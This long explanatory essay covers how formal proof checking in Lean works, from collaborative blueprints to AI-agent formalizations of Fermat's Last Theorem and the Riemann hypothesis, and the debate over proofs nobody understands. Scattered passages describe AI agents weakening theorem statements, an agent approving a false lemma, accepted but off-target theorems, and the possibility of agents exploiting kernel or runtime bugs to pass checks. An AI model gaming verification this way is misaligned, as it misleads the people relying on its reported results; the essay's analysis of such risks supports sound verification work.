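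### Dividing a proof among people who never meet

Large projects usually begin with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that splits the theorem into lemmas and shows which depends on which. The organizers then write each lemma's statement in Lean and put a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should go. Lean flags the gap but lets other people use the lemma straight away. A contributor replaces one lemma's placeholder with a proof, which Lean's kernel accepts or rejects.

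Contributors don't need to read one another's proofs because a later proof uses only the statement of an earlier theorem. For example, if someone has proved a theorem `swap` stating that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A, anyone with a proof h of A ∧ B can write `swap A B h` to get a proof of B ∧ A, no matter how `swap` was proved. Contributors do have to share definitions, since a lemma about one notion of "group" is no use to somebody working with another.

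In 2023 Terence Tao and three other mathematicians proved the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, in a 33-page paper. *Proof assistants (part 2)* (Watkins, 2025) describes how Tao then led about thirty people in formalizing the proof. Some were computer scientists, and some just enjoyed puzzles. The blueprint's dependency graph showed which pieces were still open, and each piece turned green when someone finished it. The work took about three weeks. In an interview reprinted in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026), Tao later said that there had been no need to check the contributions line by line. That left him free to manage the project, a role that de Moura compares to a program manager's in *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026).

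These graphs can be enormous. *FormaTheoria*, from a team at Tsinghua, traces everything in its project that one result in group theory, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, depends on. The resulting graph has 30,298 theorems and definitions with 186,187 links between them, and its longest chain has 458 levels. Most of the graph is shallow, though. About 29% of the items depend on nothing else in the project, and half have at most two levels beneath them. The depth comes from a small part of the graph, including a stretch of 19 levels with only one item at each.

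A long chain of lemmas need not slow a project if the organizers can state every lemma in advance, because people can then prove them all at the same time. The Tsinghua team could not do this because its AI agents started with three books and discovered along the way that they needed material from twelve more sources. A single missing lemma could therefore hold up everything that depended on it.

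The graph also shows where a mistake would do the most damage. More than 6,000 items refer directly to the project's definition of a class function, a function that takes the same value on any two conjugate elements of a group. An error in that definition could change the meaning of thousands of results, but an awkward proof of a lemma would make no difference to anyone who only used the lemma.

### The projects that built confidence

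The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It consisted of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code, data and results. The referees could not fully certify it, and the *Annals of Mathematics* hesitated before accepting Hales's paper.

Hales began the Flyspeck project in 2003 to have a computer check his entire proof of the Kepler conjecture. About 20 people contributed, and they finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 person-years of full-time work and produced 500,000 lines of proof. The team had to reorganize the original argument around a new blueprint, but they confirmed the theorem, including the parts that relied on computer calculations.

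The Flyspeck project used HOL Light and Isabelle, which follow Milner's design, so it also bears on the argument over proof objects. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams warned that formalizations can contain errors too and that mathematicians had no accepted procedure for checking them. Chow (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, concluded from another of Adams's papers on Flyspeck that auditors need to be able to export a proof object and check it with separate software. Chow added that even this check might not be fully independent, since two programs could use the same library for large-number arithmetic.

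In December 2020 Peter Scholze, who had earlier questioned Mochizuki's proof, challenged people to check one of his own results on a computer, the main theorem of liquid vector spaces. The theorem supports a new approach to analysis that he was developing with Dustin Clausen, and Scholze thought it might be his most important result. But he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details of the proof, and he still had some doubts himself. In *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin quotes Scholze as saying that while looking for the proof he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects" in his head. Scholze expected readers to have the same trouble.

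Johan Commelin and about 15 others took up the challenge as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They finished in July 2022, after about 18 months and some 90,000 lines of Lean, and confirmed that the theorem was correct. Commelin recalls that every attempt to understand the proof on paper had "failed dramatically". Lean kept track of the side conditions, which let contributors concentrate on one lemma at a time. The team also improved the mathematics by listing the properties they needed from a complicated construction and finding a simpler one that had them.

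The experiment gives some evidence that people can formalize a proof they could not follow on paper. But Scholze was one of the collaborators, so it doesn't show that they can do this without anyone who understands the proof. The blueprint also didn't settle everything at the start. The team had to adjust several definitions before they could divide up the proofs, and Commelin says they sometimes had to rewrite large parts of the project later.

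Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the commutative law x·y = y·x, imply which others. There are about 22 million possible implications. To show that one law does not imply another, someone has to find an operation that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, the game rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let x·y be the winner when x plays y, or x if they are the same. The order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But (rock·paper)·scissors is scissors, while rock·(paper·scissors) is rock, so it is not associative.

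Volunteers could work on any of these pairs without waiting for the rest. They and various automated tools settled every pair, and Lean checked all the answers. Lean's timeline lists the project as complete in December 2025. A little over a third of the implications were true. Most cases were routine, but for some, people had to invent new kinds of operation as counterexamples. No referee could have read 22 million answers, and with so many contributions from strangers and software, it would have been hard to know which to read first.

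### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In all of these projects, people did a great deal of work to translate the mathematics into code. In 2026 AI systems became able to do most of this translation, and mathematicians call the automated version autoformalization. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard had begun a five-year project to formalize part of a modern proof. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized an entire proof in 11 days, using an older approach close to Andrew Wiles's original argument.

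The final theorem uses 29,511 other theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The people on the team wrote one line of Lean, which stated the goal. Otherwise they commented occasionally on priorities and offered encouragement.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The team made progress after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that maintains a shared dependency graph. It keeps statements and proofs in separate files and describes each statement in ordinary language, so that agents can search for the results they need. The agents had the same trouble coordinating that people do, and a blueprint-like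 graph helped.

Lean accepts any result that follows from an unproved assumption, as Axiom's staff later found with the classification, so agents could waste effort on theorems that rested on a false lemma. To avoid this, the agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer argued that a certain case was fine and approved a false lemma. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on the proof.

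When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents warned the team not to announce it yet. The platform had checked each proof separately, against the statements of the lemmas it directly relied on, so it could miss errors in how the proofs connected. For example, if two lemmas relied on each other, both could pass even though neither had a real proof. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and built everything as one project, to confirm that it contained no gaps and rested only on Lean's standard axioms. They then ran two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and nanoda rechecked the whole proof.

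Buzzard also compiled the code and got the same result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but that another group had already formalized a result covering the smaller odd primes. Anthropic's agents had adapted files from that project and from Buzzard's own. He thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the new proof, since they were already sure of it. He was more interested in what would happen when machines checked parts of number theory he trusts less.

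The table below compares the project with earlier ones, using figures from Commelin, *FormaTheoria* and Anthropic.

| Project | Contributors | Time | Lines of formal proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | about 15 people | 6 years | 150,000, with libraries |
| Flyspeck | about 20 people | 11 years | 500,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | about 15 people | 18 months | 90,000 |
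| FormaTheoria | AI agents and a small team | 7 months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of AI agents | 11 days | 13 million |

The line counts are only a rough guide, because proof assistants differ and AI systems tend to write long proofs. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that fell from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

### A library is harder to build than a proof

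Fermat's Last Theorem is a single result that few people will need to build on, whereas many will build on the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry. Johan de Jong of Columbia University began it in 2005, and it has grown to about 7,500 pages, with contributions from hundreds of mathematicians. Every theorem has a proof that cites the earlier results it needs, and each result has a permanent four-character tag. Its contributors had, in effect, written much of a blueprint for formalizing the work before anyone thought of doing so.

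On 4 November 2026, Axiom released a Lean version of the whole Stacks Project, about 16 million lines long. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a library for people and AI agents to use in new proofs, with tags that link the Lean code to the original text. This could help a great deal, because a modern proof in algebraic geometry may need a long series of background results before its main argument begins. But the library is only a month old, so it is too early to say how well it will serve people who did not help build it.

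Size also makes independent checking harder. De Moura mentions one repository of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running outside checkers will not scale to projects this large. Projects of this size will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

Mathlib, the main Lean library, has grown much more slowly. It began in 2017, and more than 700 people have since contributed nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code. Contributors submit their code for review, and people who know the subject read it and often ask for changes. Since Lean has already checked the proofs, the reviewers can concentrate on whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough, and whether other people will be able to find, use and maintain the code.

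About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep its proof out of Mathlib. Claude was assessing its own work, but much of its answer consists of counts that anyone with the code can repeat. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

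The proof also contains only the special cases of theorems that it needs. Its version of Ribet's theorem is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a number theorist who wanted the general result would have to formalize it separately. Mathlib's reviewers would want the general theorem. Mathlib contributors who use AI are also expected to understand everything it has written, and nobody could honestly claim to understand all 13 million lines. Claude suggested that people could still use parts of the proof as a guide when writing new material for Mathlib.

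Experts don't have enough time for this kind of review. By mid-2026, more than 2,600 proposed changes to Mathlib were waiting. Tau Ceti, a newer library, is meant as a compromise: AI systems write the code, and people direct them toward general, reusable results. It already has more than 3 million lines. Its organizers say they are not trying to curate and digest mathematics the way Mathlib's human authors can.

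## What must people still check after a machine accepts a proof?

A proof assistant confirms that a formal proof proves a formal statement. People still have to find out whether that statement is the theorem they care about, whether the code really contains a proof of it, and whether the checker made a mistake. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard wrote a guide to this on his blog, Xena, mainly with AI-written code in mind. It asks four questions:

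1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that very statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

How carefully people must check a proof depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but are trying to prove something, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader or exploit the software. As a precaution, it counts unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. Breitner, who develops checkers for Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent attack Lean unless asked to. But an agent that has to get a difficult theorem past Lean might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem.

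### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean compiles the code anyway, because the code only defines the statement, and Lean allows false statements to be defined. The theorem Anthropic's agents proved avoids the problem by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0.

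This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could have proved the statement and the project would have got stuck. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If an agent changed the condition to "at least 1", Lean would still accept a proof, but the proof wouldn't cover values below 1, such as a half.

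Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0. The inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 is usually stated with two conditions, that a and b are each at least 0. If someone replaced them with the single condition that a + b is at least 0, the inequality would still be provable in Lean. But it would now cover a = 10 and b = −1, where it becomes √(−10) ≤ 4.5, which is true only because Lean sets √(−10) to 0.

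A one-line statement can depend on many definitions. Mathlib lacks some of those needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Buzzard found that one proposed formal statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The formal classification of finite simple groups takes its statement from a file in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, that imports over 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

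He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the definition of the Monster actually described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could have proved it. This is good evidence that the definitions don't leave anything out. It is weaker evidence that they don't let too much in, because extra groups on the list only make the theorem easier to prove.

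In other cases the code is about a different theorem from the one readers have in mind, though nobody has misstated anything. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

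Mickus and Petkevičius found something similar on Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic's agents had used for Fermat's Last Theorem. They audited ten projects from an attempt to find faster ways of multiplying large whole numbers. The platform listed five as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two established it only for particular constants. In a session they also examined, an AI model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none filled the gap the model was supposed to be working on.

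Even when a formal statement matches the official wording of a problem, people may disagree about whether it is the right problem, and Lean can't check what the people who set the problem meant. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

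AI systems can help with the comparison but can't yet replace a person. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged properly formalized had weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognized only 52.4% of the results that really had been formalized.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that makes the comparison easier for a paper's author, who knows the paper best. Beside each hypothesis of a Lean theorem, the tool shows the paper's assumption it came from, and it marks any hypothesis that the paper never states. Authors can then check the hypotheses without reading the proofs. The tool's developers tried it on their own work. For a paper on optimal transport, it proved all twelve results as printed. For one on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither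 was a main result.

### Does a Lean proof vouch for the written one?

Even when the statement is right, Lean has checked only the proof in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it. One AI agent looked for differences, and a second checked its report against the papers and the code. The proof follows the classical strategy in outline. It assumes that Fermat's equation has a solution, constructs a curve from it, proves that the curve is modular, and derives a contradiction. But many intermediate results are special cases or use different definitions.

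One difference is in the definition of "modular". In the textbook account that Asher used, a curve of this kind is modular if, among other equivalent conditions, a standard curve maps onto it in a certain way. The Lean definition instead requires a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry, whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting points on the curve. Getting from the matching numbers to the map requires another theorem, which Asher did not find in the code.

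Asher found no mathematical error in the papers or the code, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need the missing theorem. But anyone who wanted to use the map in a new formal proof would have to supply that theorem first. Lean has confirmed the final result, and it has confirmed the intermediate results as the code states them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, go further and argue that a Lean check may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. They note that in autoformalization, an AI system usually receives a faithful formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one.

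Suppose a paper claims that n² + n is always even because n² and n are both even. The reason is wrong, since both are odd when n = 3. But the theorem is true, because n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive numbers is always even. An AI system could use this second argument in its Lean proof, and Lean would accept it, but the mistake in the paper would remain. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to grade written proofs, warns that a strong prover can likewise prove the conclusion directly and miss an error in the intermediate steps.

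The main example that Bastounis and colleagues work through is one step in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The step considers two solutions of the equations and shows that they are the same. Let w be the difference between their velocities. Both the paper and the Lean code put an upper limit on a certain integral over a region of size R, but the limits are different. Slightly simplified, they are

Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]

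Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

Here C is a constant, B measures how large w is in the region, and A measures how quickly w changes from place to place. The limit in the paper does not involve A. The paper derives that limit using a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses an inequality that involves the derivative of w, which is why A appears in its limit.

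Bastounis and colleagues are right that Lean did not check this part of the paper, but their argument doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. By their own description, the statement is faithful and the proof of it is valid. An odd intermediate lemma isn't a problem either, because a true lemma can't make the final theorem false. For this reason Mickus and Petkevičius, who are strict about statements, don't require anyone to check the statements of helper lemmas once Lean has accepted the complete proof.

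"No confidence" also seems too strong for the written proof, at least when the formal proof follows the same plan. In the Navier–Stokes example, the step ends by showing that w is zero. The integral and the paper's bound on it are then both zero, so the paper's inequality is true, although Lean hasn't checked the paper's reasons for it. Where a formal lemma matches one in the paper, the check shows that the paper's lemma is true, which is some evidence for the argument that relies on it.

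Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No computer can do that for every program. But the result covers all possible texts, including ones designed to be impossible to interpret, so we can't infer from it how often an AI system will misread an ordinary paper.

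A paper's argument matters most when people want to reuse its methods. Axiom's agents found the mistake in Walter's 1986 paper on simple groups while following his argument. If they had been free to prove the theorem any way they liked, they might have missed it. Anyone who wants Lean to check a written proof therefore has to make the formal proof follow it step by step, and then check that it did. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid this, because somebody would have to check the translation too.

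### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Until someone compiles the code, the kernel has not checked the proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case it deleted his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not claim anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

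A proof that compiles can still contain errors or deceit. The main theorem might rest on an extra axiom. It might also use a familiar name for an unfamiliar definition, or notation that the author has redefined. In a project with millions of lines, nobody will find these problems by reading the code.

A Lean command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Nearly all of Mathlib uses at most three. One makes equivalent statements equal, another is a version of the axiom of choice, and the third concerns objects formed by treating different things as the same. The list also shows any gap the author has left or assumption the author has added.

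To check the statement, someone writes a short "challenge" file that imports only trusted definitions and states the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. Lean's *Comparator* then confirms that the project proves exactly this statement, with the same definitions. It uses a separate tool to export proofs as plain data, and it can pass them to nanoda, the independent checker, as well as to Lean's own kernel. People then need to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

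### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

People must still check whether the kernel itself made a mistake. For years this worry was mostly theoretical, until July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI.

The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's code had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

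De Moura traces the error to how Lean's kernel handled "nested" types. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. The definition is nested if the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter of the original type played no part in building its members, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression in place of that parameter and use it to prove a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

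Nanoda did check that expression, but it had its own bug. When an expression extracted one part of a larger object, nanoda did not check the name of the object's type. The false proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that the kernel ignored and nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its developer had modelled this part on the official kernel and copied the kernel's bug.

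Kumar published the false proof on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour. Nanoda's bug had become public, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner attributes the timing to AI models having recently become good enough to find such bugs.

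De Moura emphasizes that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. People were bound to investigate, because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be sensational. If someone had used the same trick to prove a dull lemma that everybody expected to be true, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### A checker that comes with its own proof

One response was to write more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in the Kernel Arena, where developers test them against one another. More checkers help if they fail in different ways, but lean4lean shows that they sometimes share mistakes. Breitner wanted a checker proven never to accept a contradiction.

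Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, but it was too slow. His next attempt became con-leche, and Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his close supervision. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, with less computation than the official kernel.

Con-leche's proof interprets Lean in set theory. Roughly, it treats every type as a set and every object of that type as a member of the set. A false statement is then the empty set. The proof shows that con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems only if they can all be interpreted this way. A proof of a contradiction would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one.

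This guarantee rests on several assumptions, one of which is that the set theory itself is consistent. As Hales explains, Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate between set theory and a type theory close to Lean's. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states more exactly that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this sort will always remain.

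Con-leche's own proof also had to be checked, and the official Lean kernel did that. This is circular, but the circularity probably doesn't matter much. A bug in the kernel would cause a problem only if con-leche's proof relied on it and con-leche was actually faulty where the proof was wrong.

The guarantee also covers the program as Breitner and Claude wrote it in Lean, but a computer runs a compiled version with the help of other software, called the runtime. Both the compiled version and the runtime can have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes feeding unusual inputs to a file-compression program that had been proved correct in Lean. The tests exposed a bug in Lean's runtime called a buffer overflow, in which software goes outside the memory reserved for it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)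 used another runtime bug to make Lean display its check marks beside a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so a proof that both versions accept is unlikely to have exploited such a bug.

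### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines, with no paper to explain the argument. This removed the risk that the Lean code would misrepresent a written proof, but it left experts without one to read, so checking had to rely almost entirely on the procedures Buzzard had described eight days earlier. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof met all four of his criteria.

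The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained it. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. Under the statement, every complex number s at which the function is zero has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the function is zero. Mathlib writes these exceptions as −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number, so this time 0 must count as a natural number, since n = 0 gives −2. The statement also excludes s = 1, because the zeta function has no value there but Lean has to give it one.

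Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed this definition for Mathlib. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof, as long as the proof used a genuine copy of Mathlib.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the results of each check as it finished. By that evening they included the following:

| Check | Result | What it ruled out |
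| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files) | No errors | Missing or broken code |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Gaps and hidden assumptions |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical, byte for byte | Altered definitions |
| Compare the theorems with a separate challenge file | All five match | A theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis |
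| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections | Results placed in the compiled files without the kernel's approval |
| Run nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche | All accept | Bugs that only the official kernel has |

The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four related results, one of which extends it to a large family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Nanoda and con-leche worked from an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains data but no code to run. Sutherland had compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits had exploited, so any malicious code in the library might have interfered with Lean during compilation. It could not interfere with a separate program reading the exported file. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, took 28 minutes. Con-leche took just over three minutes and accepted nearly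 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other declarations.

A few checks needed a second attempt. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five modules, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they could not handle one kind of type in it, though a newer version of con-leche could. When Sutherland last updated the results that evening, the official kernel was still checking the exported file. The communities' statement the next day listed the official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had finished.

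By then dozens of people had compiled the library on their own machines and obtained the same exported file. Two separate programs, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's. Sutherland had also posted the exported proof, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the checks without compiling anything.

### What people still have to trust

After all of this, someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis on the strength of the Lean proof is still trusting the following:

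- The definitions in Mathlib, including those of the complex numbers and the zeta function, mean what mathematicians think they mean.
- The set theory that corresponds to Lean's logic is consistent.
- The checkers do not all have bugs that this proof happens to exploit. Con-leche's proof makes this much less likely, but somebody still has to confirm that the proof's own formal statement says what it should.
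- The tool that exports proofs, and the programs that read the exported file, did not change the theorem along the way.
- The compilers, operating systems and hardware did not produce the same wrong answer on many different machines.
- The people who reported the results did so accurately. Most readers will never run a checker themselves, though they can reasonably expect that someone would have objected if the results had been false.

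None of these is much of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis. Its statement is short and uses definitions that many people have worked with, and enough people ran enough different programs that a shared error would be a remarkable coincidence. There is more reason to worry about the classification of finite simple groups. More checkers could make an error in its proof even less likely, but they could not show whether those 5,600 lines describe the right groups. Somebody who knows the sporadic groups will have to read the definitions to check that.

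## What is missing when a proof is certified but not understood?

Once several checkers had accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could be about as sure of the result as they are of any theorem, but nobody could explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge had released only Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that was a joke and said it was more like 60,000, most of them probably unnecessary.

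Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much this matters, and some deny that the code is a proof at all.

### Is it a proof?

The case for accepting a proof that nobody understands goes back about a hundred years, to David Hilbert's definition of a proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes that definition as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". The definition does not require anyone to understand the proof. Lean's rules are different, but Alpöge's code is a proof in the same spirit, and the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in it.

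People who take this view can still want an explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes the reaction of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available and expects that distilling the ideas will take years. On this view, explaining a theorem is a separate job from checking it, and it helps to know first that the theorem is true.

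A second attempt at the same problem shows why. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo wrote it for human readers, and one expert had been reading it for months. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized it in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Anyone trying to learn from Masullo's paper would have been studying an argument that, in effect, assumed its conclusion.

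People also accept some theorems without any explanation. A standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. Mathematicians proved this by searching the 16-clue configurations by computer and finding none that worked. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, point out that the search doesn't show why the number is 17, yet hardly anyone thinks it worth looking for an error. They add that many traditional proofs may not explain their theorems either, so explanation can't be what makes something a proof.

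In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two kinds of proof. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think a genuine proof has to be both, and they made this argument about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result two months before the Riemann proof. They accept that a Lean certificate provides certainty, but they say a certified answer is not yet a solution. They consider an inspiring argument that fails to establish its conclusion at least as serious a problem as a logical proof that is not intelligible.

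Their strongest argument is about what a proof gives its reader. Someone who follows a proof has their own reasons to believe the theorem, whereas someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis today is relying on software and the people who ran it. Rerunning the checkers would tell them only that a computer had accepted a file, which is closer to an experimental result. Tanswell and Berg discuss the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's standard that an expert should become convinced just by considering each step. Nobody can do this with 17 million lines. The usual reply, which Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker gave in 1980, is that ordinary proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people calculated correctly.

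Weatherall and Wolfson go further than De Toffoli and Duede. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, they argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

Much of this disagreement is about what "proof" means. If a proof must have readers who understand it, Alpöge's file could become a proof next year without any change to its text. It seems clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof but not yet an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede are still right that something is missing. As they note, even the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes for these problems, says it wants proofs to provide understanding as well as certainty.

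### What Thurston meant

The view that understanding is the point of mathematics is much older than AI proofs. Its best-known defender is William Thurston. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he asks how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" and treats proving theorems as one part of the answer. He thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the computer's work, and that people believed the theorem but still wanted to understand it.

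One of the essay's examples is the derivative, which people can think of as the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or a formal condition on small quantities. These describe the same thing but suggest different ideas, and Thurston observed that the differences start to disappear when someone translates them into exact definitions. A formal proof can preserve all the logic of an argument but lose the pictures that helped people find it. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes a later comment in which Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

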